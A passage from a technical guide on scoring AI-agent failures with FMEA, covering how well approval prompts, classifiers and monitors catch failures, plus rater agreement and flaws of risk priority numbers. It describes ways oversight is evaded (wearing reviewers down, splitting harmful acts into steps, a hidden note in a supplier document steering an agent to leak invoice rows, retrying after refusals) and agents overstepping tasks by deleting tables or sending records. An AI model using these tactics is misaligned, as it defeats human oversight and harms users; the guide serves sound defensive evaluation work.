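|---|---|---|
| Before the action takes effect | The user rejects the request to delete | Caught |
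| Afterwards, in time to undo it | An alert fires and staff restore the table before the service needs it | Caught |
| When someone complains | Customers report that the service is down | Escaped |

The detection score should cover failures caught before the action or in time to undo it, because both prevent the harm. It should not cover failures found through complaints, because a complaint comes from someone the failure has already hurt.

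The time available for undoing an action depends on the failure mode. An unreviewed change to a shared service may do no damage until other teams next build their software, which could be an hour or more later. Customer records sent in a message cannot be recovered once it leaves, so an alert one minute later does not count when working out D's escape rate. The same alert can therefore count for one line of the worksheet but not for another.

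Undoing an action also takes time. If restoring a table takes 4 hours and recovering from a deletion that escapes detection takes 2,000, the team can ignore the 4 hours. If the two figures are closer, it should list caught failures on a separate line.

### The checks an agent faces

Permission limits act earliest. An agent with read-only access to the live database can't use that access to delete a table. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents can respect every boundary and still exceed the task. For example, an agent with permission to send email can send the wrong attachment.

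Approval prompts ask the user before the agent acts, but they work only if they are switched on and informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of file problems caused by agents, and weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

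Log monitoring is software that reads the record of the agent's actions and raises alerts. The AI-FMEA in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* lists observable signals separately from controls. This distinction matters because a signal that nobody acts on in time doesn't lower the escape rate.

Human review of the finished work catches stray edits and faulty changes, but it can miss actions the agent took along the way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that the effects of these actions may never appear in the code. For example, a reviewer reading the agent's patch has no reason to suspect that a table is missing.

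All of these rates depend on how often the check is running. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions with the company's coding agent start with permission prompts bypassed. If a prompt misses 10% of failures when it is on, and is off in a quarter of sessions, the escape rate is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.10, or 32.5%, more than three times the 10% that a test of the prompt alone would give.

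### Measuring an escape rate

Ordinary logs are a poor source for escape rates, because nobody may know about the failures that every check missed. Testers can instead plant known failures and count how many get through:

escape rate = planted failures not stopped before harm ÷ all planted failures

Suppose the invented team sets up a disposable copy of its systems, with its usual checks and staff, and has the agent ask 40 times to delete a live table. Users reject 14 of the requests. In 6 of the other 26 cases, a log alert lets staff restore the table in time. The remaining 20 get through, so the escape rate is 50% and the detection score is 10. The 95% interval, 34% to 66%, is inside the top band, so 40 planted requests are enough to settle the score.

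Forty planted changes are too few to score detection for finding B. If 2 of them escape, the escape rate is 5%, but the confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 17%, which covers scores from 6 to 9. Even a check that caught all 40 could have a true escape rate of 7%.

Anthropic ran a much larger test of this kind. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of the commands and let 86% through. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier model allows or blocks each action in the user's place. The classifier let 116 through, or 11%.

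We can use the same counts to work out how many commands would pass both checks. Testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so the other 110, or 10.4% of the total, would have passed both. If the checks were independent, we would expect 9.5%, the testers' escape rate times the classifier's (0.864 × 0.110). Multiplying slightly underestimated the combined escape rate here, and would underestimate it far more for two checks with the same blind spot. However, Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were also working in a mock project with nothing of their own to lose, so their escape rate may be higher than it would be in real work.

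The detection rate depends on when in the session testers plant the failure. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that, because of this kind of fatigue, a system that sends more actions for approval can be less safe than one that sends fewer. If so, adding a prompt to catch the needless comments in finding E could raise the escape rate of finding A.

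The rate also varies between failure modes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 people without software backgrounds approve or reject each of 18 actions in a simulated day, 7 of which went beyond the task. They approved 96 of the 238 requests for those 7 actions, or 40%. Only 7 people let the agent announce publicly that they were travelling, while 30 let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. Some of the 30 may have wanted the call, so approving it was not necessarily a mistake. Testers should therefore plant only failures that a competent reviewer would reject, and measure each failure mode separately.

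Invented failures may be easier to catch than real ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented data leaks but 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents attempted in employees' real sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

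A blocked agent may also try again. In auto mode, the agent is stopped after three refusals in a row. If it repeated a dangerous action and each attempt had a 17% chance of passing, it would succeed before the third refusal 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). The real figure is probably lower, because Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around a refusal and a second attempt is often safer. Still, the escape rate should be measured per run rather than per attempt, because occurrence is also measured per run.

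### Published anchors

Mercolli and colleagues give numbers for the detection scale, which they took from a 2016 report on radiotherapy by the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. The lowest score is for failures with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of going undetected, and the highest for those with more than a 0.2 chance. These anchors are now mainly of historical interest for agents, since they come from clinics with long-established safety checks. The measured rates for agent checks sit near the top of that range:

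| Check | Planted or recorded failures that escaped | Rate | Score on the invented team's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers shown a dangerous command (Anthropic) | 910 of 1,053 | 86% | 10 |
| Users approving every action (Yan) | 96 of 238 | 40% | 10 |
| Classifier, real dangerous actions (Anthropic) | 9 of 52 | 17% | 9 |
| Classifier, same commands as the testers (Anthropic) | 116 of 1,053 | 11% | 9 |
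| Classifier, synthetic data leaks (Anthropic) | 57 of 1,000 | 5.7% | 8 |

Both groups of people would also score 10 on the 2016 anchors, although one let through twice as many failures as the other. A team that relies on approval prompts will probably find that its detection scores hardly distinguish one finding from another.

The detection score also doesn't account for false alarms. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages, a quick filter and then a slower review of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the real dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the review raised the misses to 17% and cut the false alarms to 0.4%. The filter alone gets the better detection score because it misses fewer dangerous actions, but most users would soon switch it off because it blocks so many ordinary ones.

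### Failures that no single step reveals

All the plants so far were single actions. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* reported on a year of attacks by the company's red team on deployed agents. Bypassing human approval was the failure the testers exploited most consistently. They wore users down with requests until they approved by habit, took advantage of systems that didn't ask for approval every time, and split harmful acts into steps, none of which clearly needed review. In several cases, an attack ran from an outside input to data theft or similar harm with no human involvement after the agent started.

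Microsoft also found it hard to detect attacks in which someone plants data early in a session to bias the agent's later reasoning. Neither the planted data nor any later step looks abnormal by itself, so detection requires analyzing the whole session, which most of the systems could not do. A team can't take an escape rate from the report because Microsoft gives no counts and its testers were looking for weaknesses. The finding is still a reason to include whole sessions among the failures a team plants to test its detection.

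*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) did this with approval prompts. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A note hidden in a supplier's document leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report file, and the agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

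Eighty volunteers each saw one of four versions of the prompt, and each group saw 120 unsafe requests in total. With a conventional prompt, people approved 66 of them (55%). With a prompt that showed the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps, they approved 39 (32.5%). A fourth group saw the same facts arranged around one statement of the combined effect and approved 29 (24%). It is uncertain whether this arrangement is better than the plain log, because the interval for the difference runs from 20 points fewer approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with each of these two versions.

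Hossain and colleagues also tested an automatic monitor that records the sources of every file the agent writes. It detected 107 of 120 violating requests, an escape rate of 11%. On the invented team's scale, that lowers the detection score from 10 to 9.

### Whether detection lowers the risk

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects to including detection at all, because better detection can cut a failure's RPN drastically while the hazard stays the same. He also notes that many methods leave out a separate factor for control, since analysts can express it as a lower probability or a smaller impact.

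Krisper is right about severity, because deleting the live table causes a loss of 2,000 hours each time it gets through, however good the monitoring is. But the basic equation he recommends is impact times probability, and a check that stops a failure in time makes the loss less probable. For finding A, the expected loss is 0.002 × 0.5 × 2,000 = 2 hours per run. If better checks cut the escape rate from 50% to 5%, the expected loss falls to 0.2 hours per run.

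Mercolli and colleagues make the same point with a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to cause an accident. In their example, a model analyses medical images and physicians interpret the output. A faulty output leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians miss the error. To avoid bias, the analysts ignore existing checks in the first pass and give an unreliable model a detection score of 10. In the second pass, they may lower the score to reflect the physicians' review.

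This reply depends on a check that works before the harm occurs and independently of the failure. Krisper's objection holds when the harm occurs at the same time as the failure, as with a leaked record, when an alert reaches nobody who can act, or when the failure disables the check. Microsoft advises building approval prompts from the agent's actual tool calls, because a hijacked agent that describes its own actions can make a harmful one sound harmless. If the agent writes those descriptions, an escape rate measured without a hijacking is weak evidence of the rate during one.

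### Counting a check twice

Krisper's remark that control can go into the probability also points to a common mistake, which is to put it there and then score detection as well. Take finding B, where the agent pushes an unreviewed change in 5% of runs and 5% of those changes escape. The correct expected loss is

0.05 × 0.05 × 200 hours = 0.5 hours per run

Now suppose the team takes occurrence from incident reports, which list only the changes that broke something. That rate is already 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If the team applies the escape rate again, it gets

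0.0025 × 0.05 × 200 hours = 0.025 hours per run

The result is twenty times too low, and the occurrence score drops from 8 to 5 while the detection score stays at 8. The error is largest for failures with the best checks, because the escape rate that the team applies twice is smallest for those failures.

A team can count failures consistently in two ways. It can count every attempt, including those that a check blocked, and score detection on the checks that follow. Or it can count only harmful outcomes and leave detection out. The hypothetical team counts attempts, so its run logs must record refused actions as well as completed ones.

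Test conditions can make the occurrence and detection scores partly overlap. If the 1,000 runs had a permission limit in force and the logs left out the actions it refused, the occurrence score already reflects that limit. The planted failures should then start past the limit, so that they test only the remaining prompts, monitoring and review. The team would also need to recount occurrences if anyone relaxed the limit.

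A severity score can also include the effect of a check. This happens in ratings that count detectability, like those in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, and in estimates of repair hours that assume an alert brings staff in quickly. For finding A, the 2,000 hours should describe a deletion that nobody caught in time.

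## Checking that raters agree

All the scores in the worksheet so far come from one team. If another team would have scored the same findings differently, the order of repairs depends partly on who did the scoring. No formula for combining the scores can remove that dependence, because every formula uses those scores as inputs.

Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different people give the same ratings to the same cases. Test-retest reliability is the extent to which the same person gives the same ratings to the same cases on two occasions. Low reliability means the ranking can't be trusted, but high reliability doesn't make it right, because raters can share a mistake.

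### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which two raters give the same score. But raters who guess will sometimes match, and a plain percentage treats a gap of one point like a gap of seven. Weighted kappa corrects for both. Suppose two engineers on the invented team, Ana and Ben, score severity without consulting each other:

| Finding | Ana | Ben | Squared gap |
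|---|---|---|---|
| A. Deletes a live database table | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| B. Pushes an unreviewed change | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| C. Edits files outside the folder | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| D. Sends customer records to an outsider | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| E. Posts needless comments | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The average squared gap is 6/5, or 1.2. To find what chance would give, we compare each of Ana's five scores with each of Ben's five, as though Ben had assigned his scores to the findings at random. The average squared gap over those 25 pairs is 16.64. Then

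weighted kappa = 1 − 1.2/16.64 = 0.93

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Ana and Ben match exactly on only two findings, and their unweighted kappa, which counts only exact matches as agreement, is 0.32.

The 0.93 looks better than it should, because the five findings range from trivial to disastrous and almost any two engineers would put E below D. For A, B and D alone, the same scores give a weighted kappa of 0.65. The team should check agreement on these three separately, because they are the candidates for the top of the list. It should also use more than five findings, because changing just one score, Ben's 2 for E, to a 6 would lower the kappa for all five to 0.76.

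Squaring the gaps between ratings treats the gap from 3 to 5 as equal to the gap from 6 to 8. That is reasonable on the half-decade scale, where two steps make a factor of ten (except at the open-ended top), but harder to defend on a scale defined in words.

If raters estimate quantities such as repair hours, the team can use an intraclass correlation instead. This is the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences between findings, rather than from differences between raters or random error. The invented hours run from 0.5 to 100,000, so the team should take logarithms first, or the result would depend almost entirely on finding D.

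Statistical software usually offers two versions of the intraclass correlation, "consistency" and "absolute agreement". Suppose Ben had scored every finding two points below Ana. The consistency version ignores a constant difference and would give 1, while weighted kappa would give 0.80. Ana's and Ben's rankings would be identical, but a rule to fix every finding with a severity of 8 or more would select A, B and D from Ana's scores and only A and D from Ben's.

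### Two hospital teams, one process

For a doctoral thesis, *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010), two teams carried out the same FMEA in parallel. They analysed the use of two intravenous antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, in adult patients at two London teaching hospitals run by the same NHS trust. Staff have to monitor the level of these drugs in the blood because too much can damage the kidneys or hearing.

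Each team had seven members, including at least one senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse, and held four 90-minute meetings. Both teams had the same hospital guidelines, facilitators, start and end points for the process, and ten-point scales with written descriptions. They settled every score by consensus.

The teams mapped the process in much the same way, and each listed 50 failures. Only 17 of these matched, a third of each list, and none of the 17 had the same RPN in both. Some of the matches were:

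| Failure on both lists | Team 1's RPN | Team 2's RPN |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has no line in a vein for the drug | 16 | 240 |
| Drug is out of stock | 16 | 210 |
| Dose given at the wrong time | 100 | 576 |
| Wrong dose prescribed | 80 | 160 |
| No doctor writes the prescription | 96 | 80 |

Across all 50 failures, team 1's RPNs ran from 12 to 168 and team 2's from 32 to 576. A rule to act on every RPN of 168 or more would have selected 3 failures from team 1's list and 34 from team 2's. A threshold of 200 would have selected none of team 1's.

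The two teams ranked the failures differently, and their top fives had no failure in common, so their disagreement went beyond team 2 giving higher scores. The RPNs that Shebl lists for the 17 shared failures give a rank correlation of about 0.4, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The missing prescription ranked fourth highest of the 17 for team 1 and lowest for team 2, although this comparison is loose because team 2 had split that failure into three lines.

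The teams' severity and detection scores differed by more than chance would explain. The difference in their occurrence scores fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.069), but 17 cases are too few to show that the teams agreed on occurrence.

The teams' membership may explain part of the difference. Team 1 had a laboratory manager and mapped laboratory analysis as a separate step, while team 2 had four pharmacists and included two pharmacy reviews. Their recommended fixes also differed, with only 9 of the 65 appearing on both lists.

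Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021), in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, had two independent teams of volunteer pharmacists analyse how a Sri Lankan hospital dispenses medicines. The teams found similar numbers of failure modes, 48 and 42, but these were distributed differently across the steps of the process. For handing over the medicine with spoken instructions, one team found 14 failure modes and the other 6. For selecting pre-packed medicines, the counts were 5 and 12. This was a single comparison, so it doesn't show how much FMEA teams usually differ.

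Testers who work from run logs have an advantage because the logs already contain many of the failures, which the teams then only have to score. But the London teams also gave different scores to failures that both had listed.

Agreement between the London teams would not have made their analyses accurate. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the two analyses with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, 7 were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. The teams also gave a severity of 5 to 7 to most of the failures that matched reported incidents, but staff had reported every such incident as causing minor harm or none.

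The incident reports are a weak standard. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which reporting systems caught only about 6% of the adverse events found by reviewing patient records. Also, staff reported what had happened, while the teams may have been imagining the worst that could happen. For an AI agent, the equivalent check is to compare the estimated repair hours with the hours later repairs take.

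### Middle scores and words for probability

Raters tend to avoid the ends of a scale. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a blog post on the work of the risk analyst Douglas Hubbard, reports his finding that 75% of responses on a five-point scale are a 3 or a 4.

Clustered scores can make raters appear to agree when they don't. Suppose two people guess at random but follow Hubbard's pattern, with 3 and 4 equally common and the other three scores splitting the remaining 25% evenly. They will give the same score 30% of the time and come within one point of each other 72% of the time. A team whose raters are within one point 72% of the time may therefore be seeing only chance agreement, which kappa corrects for.

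Raters who avoid the top of the scale also understate the most harmful failures the most. If a cautious rater gives finding D a severity of 8 instead of 10 on the half-decade scale, the score represents a loss of 100,000 hours as at most 300.

Raters can also choose the same word for a probability and mean different things. The post cites research by David Budescu and colleagues, who found that people interpret such terms very differently, even with specific guidelines on their meaning. Suppose Ana and Ben both call a failure "likely", but Ana means 5% of runs and Ben means 40%. A kappa calculated from their words would count this as perfect agreement, although the two rates differ by a factor of eight. Asking raters for a percentage and converting it to a score afterwards reveals the difference.

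An international standard on risk assessment lists among the limitations of risk matrices that "there tends to be significant variation between raters" (quoted in Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015, *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*). The same paper quotes guidance from the UK's National Health Service, which requires a matrix to give consistent results when staff from different professions use it. A hospital still has to test whether its own matrix meets this requirement.

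### AI models as raters

A language model can judge thousands of runs using the same instructions, but the verdicts still depend on which model does the judging. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters. Their system, built at Microsoft Research, uses one model to write tests for a target and another to judge the target's responses, then uses the verdicts to guide the next tests. The judge also rates each failure on severity and three other factors, and the system combines the four ratings into a risk score.

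The researchers used each of seven models as both test writer and judge, with Kimi K2.6 always as the target. They ran each of the 49 pairings once. The choice of test writer accounted for 73.9% of the variation in failure rates and the choice of judge for 5.6%. The remaining 20.5% came from particular pairings and from chance, which can't be separated with only one run per pairing.

The 5.6% understates the judge's importance because GPT-5.5 was far better at finding failures than the other test writers. Its tests produced an average failure rate of 57.8%, against 12.7% to 25.8% for the rest. If we repeat the calculation on the published rates without GPT-5.5 as a test writer, the test writer's share falls to 40% and the judge's rises to 22%. Even with GPT-5.5 writing every test, the failure rate ranged from 27.7% with Claude Opus 4.8 as judge to 77.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Those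 two runs did not contain the same tests, because each judge's verdicts had steered its own run.

Zhang and colleagues also had all seven judges score the same set of Kimi's responses to stored prompts. Each judge flagged between 0% and 5.5% of them. The researchers call these rates low and close together, which is fair compared with a rate of 77%. But if a team converted them to occurrence scores, the strictest judge's rate would give an 8, while the rates from the two judges that flagged nothing would suggest a 1.

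In a separate test, six models each reviewed 282 verdicts from a run in which Kimi had written the tests, answered them and judged the answers. The reviewers agreed with the pass or fail verdict in 98.9% of the 1,692 reviews and accepted the whole judgement, including its reasoning and evidence, in 97.5%.

These raw percentages include some agreement due to chance. In the role experiment, Kimi had a failure rate of 17.5% when it held all three roles. If the reviewed run had a similar rate, reviewers who marked 17.5% of cases as failures at random would have agreed with the verdicts 71% of the time. The 98.9% agreement would then correspond to a kappa of about 0.96, which is still very high.

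There is less evidence on graded scores. The reviewers' scores differed from Kimi's by an average of 3.07 points on a scale from 0 to 100, but these scores rated the quality of the target's answer, which the system keeps separate from risk. This comparison does not measure agreement on severity or on the combined risk score, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that risk scores are less stable than verdicts. The reviewers also graded the quality of Kimi's judging, and their average grades for the same 282 judgements ranged from 87 to 98 out of 100. So models that agree on nearly every verdict can still use a numerical scale differently.

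Agreement varied with the kind of failure:

| Kind of failure | Cases | Reviewers agreed with the verdict | Accepted the whole judgement | Average gap in answer quality (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes more permissions than it needs | 9 | 100% | 100% | 1.48 |
| Agent combines tools harmfully | 16 | 100% | 100% | 1.53 |
| Model makes unsupported claims | 75 | 97.1% | 95.3% | 3.54 |
| Model misstates its own uncertainty | 13 | 98.7% | 89.7% | 6.42 |

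The invented team's five findings are all visible actions, so models would probably agree on whether each one happened, but they might not agree on how bad it was.

All the reviewers were language models, which may share blind spots, and nobody compared the verdicts with human ones. Each reviewer also saw Kimi's judgement after making its own, which may have pulled its final answer towards Kimi's. Zhang and colleagues recommend having humans label a sample of cases and using several judges for ambiguous categories.

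### A procedure for scoring

Each rater should score every finding alone before the team discusses any of them. Consensus scores hide disagreement, and the London teams' results don't show how much members of the same team differed. Team 1 had agreed to score individually between meetings, but only two of its seven members sent in their scores, and the rest said they had no time. Setting aside the first half hour of a meeting for silent scoring avoids this problem. *Risk assessment of failure during transitioning from in-centre to home haemodialysis* used a similar order, with teams in Singapore and London working independently and then adjusting their analysis together. The team should calculate kappa from the scores people gave before the discussion.

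The discussion can then focus on gaps of two points or more, which on the half-decade scale mean that the raters' estimates differ by a factor of at least three, and usually closer to ten. Some gaps come from facts that only one rater knows. If Ana gives finding A a severity of 10 and Ben gives it a 5, Ben may be assuming there is a working backup, which someone can test by trying to restore from it. Averaging the two scores to 7.5 would be wrong whether or not the backup works.

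If raters still disagree, the worksheet should show the range of their scores and the reason for it. For finding D, the entry would be "occurrence 1 to 5; no failures in 1,000 reruns, one earlier sighting". The team can then work out the ranking once with the lowest score and once with the highest, and needs to settle the disagreement only if the two rankings lead to different repairs.

Reference cases keep scoring consistent from one campaign to the next. They are perhaps ten or twenty old findings, with their evidence and agreed scores. Every new rater scores them before starting. An AI judge should score them too, and rescore them whenever someone changes the model or its instructions. The set should include harmless runs, to show how many false alarms a judge raises. When a real repair shows that an estimate was wrong, the team should correct the reference score.

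After a fix, someone other than the engineer who made it should rescore the finding. Shebl and colleagues warn that when a team's aim becomes lowering the RPN, its attention shifts away from preventing harm. But changing the rater can also change the score. For *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Shebl, Franklin and colleagues interviewed 21 people who led medicines teams in British hospitals, 20 of them pharmacists. One pharmacist from the study, quoted in Westgard QC's *Pop Quiz*, said that if the scoring team changes halfway through, "things change dramatically".

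The team can separate the effect of a fix from the difference between raters by giving the new rater the evidence from before and after the fix, in random order and without labels. Suppose Ben repairs the deployment tool behind finding B, which had an occurrence score of 8. If Ana, the new rater, scores the old runs 7 and the new runs 4, the fix accounts for three points of the drop from 8 to 4, and the difference between raters accounts for the other point.

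## Multiplying the scores into a risk priority number

Once the raters have agreed on the scores, the invented team multiplies severity, occurrence and detection for each finding and sorts the findings by the result. The last column shows the expected loss, which is the failure rate times the escape rate times the hours of repair work.

| Finding | S × O × D | RPN | Expected loss (hours per run) |
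|---|---|---|---|
| B. Pushes an unreviewed change | 8 × 8 × 8 | 512 | 0.5 |
| A. Deletes a live database table | 10 × 5 × 10 | 500 | 2 |
| C. Edits files outside the folder | 5 × 10 × 10 | 500 | 1 |
| E. Posts needless comments | 3 × 9 × 9 | 243 | 0.02 |

Finding D is missing because the engineers still disagree about its occurrence score.

The RPN correctly puts E last, since needless comments waste only about a minute per run. But it wrongly puts B first, which is a rank reversal, because B wastes only a quarter as much time as A. It also ties A and C, although A wastes twice as much time as C. An engineer with time for one repair would fix B and leave the most time-consuming of the four failures in place.

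The reversal happens because, when three scores have a fixed sum, their product is largest if all three are equal. B's scores add up to 24, and 512 is the largest product possible for that sum. A's scores add up to 25, but they are uneven, so their product is smaller than B's. Rare, severe failures usually have uneven scores, so the RPN tends to rank them too low.

Bowles presented the main objections to the RPN at a conference in 2003, and the journal version, *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005), lists four. The method treats ordinal numbers as quantities. Its scale has gaps. Failures with very different characteristics can share one RPN. A small change in one score can have a large or a small effect on the RPN, depending on the other two scores.

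### Ties and gaps

Three ten-point scales allow 1,000 combinations of scores but only 120 different products. An RPN of 11, 13 or 22 is impossible, for example, because no score from 1 to 10 has a factor of 11 or 13. *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) reports that 88% of the range from 1 to 1,000 is empty. The gaps are widest at the top, where the four highest possible values are 1,000, 900, 810 and 800.

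Gaps between the possible numbers do little harm by themselves, because a ranking needs only an order. They mislead people who treat the size of a gap as meaningful. A drop from 1,000 to 900 looks like a substantial improvement, but it takes only a one-point change in one of the three scores.

Ties are a bigger problem, because combinations of scores with the same RPN can differ greatly in risk. RPNs of 60, 72 and 120 can each come from 24 different combinations. Scores of 10, 6 and 1 give an RPN of 60, and so do scores of 3, 4 and 5. On the invented team's scales, where two steps make a factor of ten, the first set adds up to 17 steps and the second to 12, so the first has an expected loss about 300 times higher.

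*Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) gives an example using the rating criteria from the car industry's FMEA manual. Although the scale runs to 1,000, an RPN of 360 is higher than the RPNs of 862 of the 1,000 possible combinations of scores. Fifteen combinations share it. In one, a hazardous failure occurs without warning in about one vehicle in three, and engineers have a moderately high chance of catching it at the design stage (10 × 9 × 4). In another, a flaw in fit and finish affects just as many vehicles, and nobody can detect it at the design stage (4 × 9 × 10).

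Adding the scores would not separate these two, because both sets add up to 23. Ranking them equally assumes that six steps of severity matter as much as six steps of detection. This is reasonable if each step on both scales multiplies a quantity by the same factor, but there is no way to check that when the severity scale is defined in words.

Using fewer levels doesn't remove the ties either. One of Wheeler's clients switched to a four-point scale with the values 1, 3, 6 and 9, which gives 64 combinations but only 16 different products.

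### Relabelling the scale

The scores are ordinal, so a team can replace the numbers on a scale with any others in the same order without losing information. The ranking should therefore stay the same, but it may not. Take two failures that a team rates for severity and occurrence on five-point scales:

| Failure | Scores | Product | Scores with labels 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
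| X | 5 and 1 | 5 | 16 and 1 | 16 |
| Y | 2 and 3 | 6 | 2 and 4 | 8 |

Y ranks above X with the ordinary labels, but the doubling labels reverse the order even though the raters have made the same judgements. Krisper lists both doubling and numbering from 0 to 4 among the ways to number five ranks. Numbering from 0 to 4 would make X's product 4 × 0 = 0, so the most severe kind of failure would seem to carry no risk.

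The same thing happens to the invented team's findings. If the ten levels of each scale are labeled 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, the products for A and C are both 4,194,304 and the product for B is 2,097,152. A and C now share first place, and B drops from first to third.

Using the same 1-to-10 scales everywhere makes RPN results easier to repeat, but it doesn't make them correct, because the order of A and B still depends on the choice of labels and not on anything the raters know about the failures.

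### Equal steps in score, unequal steps in risk

Ciani and colleagues show that the effect of raising one score by a point depends on the other two scores. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the RPN if occurrence and detection are both 8, but only 1 if they are both 1.

The bands on occurrence scales make this worse. A rating table from the FMEA consultancy Quality-One gives an occurrence score of 10 to failures that affect at least 100 vehicles per thousand, and a 5 to failures that affect 2 per thousand. The first kind of failure is at least fifty times as common, but its RPN is only twice as high if the other two scores are equal.

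For the same reason, the RPN understates the benefit of a repair. Suppose the invented team improves its alerts so that 25% of finding A's deletions escape instead of 50%. The expected loss halves, from 2 hours per run to 1, but the detection score falls only from 10 to 9, so the RPN falls by only a tenth, from 500 to 450. Cutting the escape rate to 5% would reduce the loss by nine-tenths but the RPN by only a fifth.

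Teams that choose repairs by the drop in RPN can therefore choose badly. Amazon Web Services' *Implementation guidelines for FMEA*, for software teams, recommend the strategies that reduce RPN most for the time and resources available. Suppose the example team has two possible repairs, each taking a day. It can halve A's escape rate with better alerts, or change the agent's instructions to cut needless comments from 20% of runs to 2%. Changing the instructions lowers E's RPN by 54, from 243 to 189, while the better alerts lower A's by 50. But the new instructions save 0.018 hours per run, and the better alerts save an hour per run.

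### Adding scores on logarithmic scales

The invented team's scales have a property that makes a better calculation possible. Because every step multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor, the scores are logarithms with the decimals rounded off. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

log(failure rate × escape rate × hours) = log(failure rate) + log(escape rate) + log(hours)

The sum of the three scores therefore follows the logarithm of the expected loss. With the team's bands, the relation is

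S + O + D ≈ 2 × log₁₀(expected loss) + 24.5

The factor of 2 is there because two steps make a factor of ten, and the 24.5 depends only on where the bands start. The formula matches the four findings closely:

| Finding | Expected loss (hours per run) | Value from the formula | S + O + D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 25.1 | 25 | 500 |
| C | 1 | 24.5 | 25 | 500 |
| B | 0.5 | 23.9 | 24 | 512 |
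| E | 0.02 | 21.1 | 21 | 243 |

Adding the scores correctly ranks B below A and C. A and C still tie because they differ by less than one step.

Rounding can put each score off by half a step, so two findings with the same sum can differ in expected loss by a factor of about 30. A finding can score one point lower than another and have nearly ten times the expected loss. The sums give a reliable order only when they differ by at least about three points and no score is in the open-ended top band. A is correctly ranked one point above B, but rounding could easily have reversed their order.

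The team can add the scores only if they are already on a logarithmic scale. Taking the logarithm of a finished RPN leaves the order and the ties unchanged. Ciani and colleagues found no record of anyone using that formula on a real system.

Jens Braband, an engineer at Siemens's rail business, proposed replacing the RPN with the sum. In *Definition and Analysis of a New Risk Priority Number Concept*, Braband (2004) calls the sum the Improved Risk Priority Number and claims that it is as easy to use as the RPN but is based on a sound model of risk. According to Ciani and colleagues, the 2018 edition of IEC 60812, the international standard for FMEA, includes the sum as an alternative when analysts can quantify the factors on a logarithmic scale.

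In *Risikoorientierte Beurteilung von potenziellen Sicherheitsmängeln* (2009), Braband, de Stefano and Stutzbach describe a related method for judging possible railway safety defects, designed to meet a German pre-standard. They report that versions of it had worked well in practice for several years. All three worked for Siemens, so this is the developers' own assessment.

Car makers also add scores. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in cars, engineers rate a hazard's severity, the driver's exposure to it and how easily the driver can control it. As Krisper explains, the sum determines how strict the development process must be. A sum of 6 or less means ordinary quality management, 7 means class A, 8 class B, 9 class C and 10 class D. Multiplying the scores would not separate the classes as cleanly, because a product of 12 can come from scores of 2, 2 and 3, which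 is class A, or from 3, 4 and 1, which is class B.

Wheeler would reject the sum for most FMEA scales because he holds that ordinal numbers can't be added or multiplied. Relabelling the scales supports his objection. On five-point scales, scores of 4 and 1 add up to 5, less than the 6 for scores of 3 and 3, but with the doubling labels the sums are 9 and 8, so the order flips. Evenly spaced logarithms avoid this problem because they are more than ordinal. Each step multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor, which rules out relabelling.

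Many published scales have unequal steps. On the AWS occurrence scale, the step from yearly to monthly failures is a factor of 12, from monthly to weekly about 4, and from weekly to daily 7. On Quality-One's table, most steps are a factor of 2 or 2.5, but the bottom two are factors of 5 and 10. A team using such a scale has to redraw the bands with equal steps before adding the scores. It also has to use the same step for severity, occurrence and detection, or weight the scores to make up for the difference.

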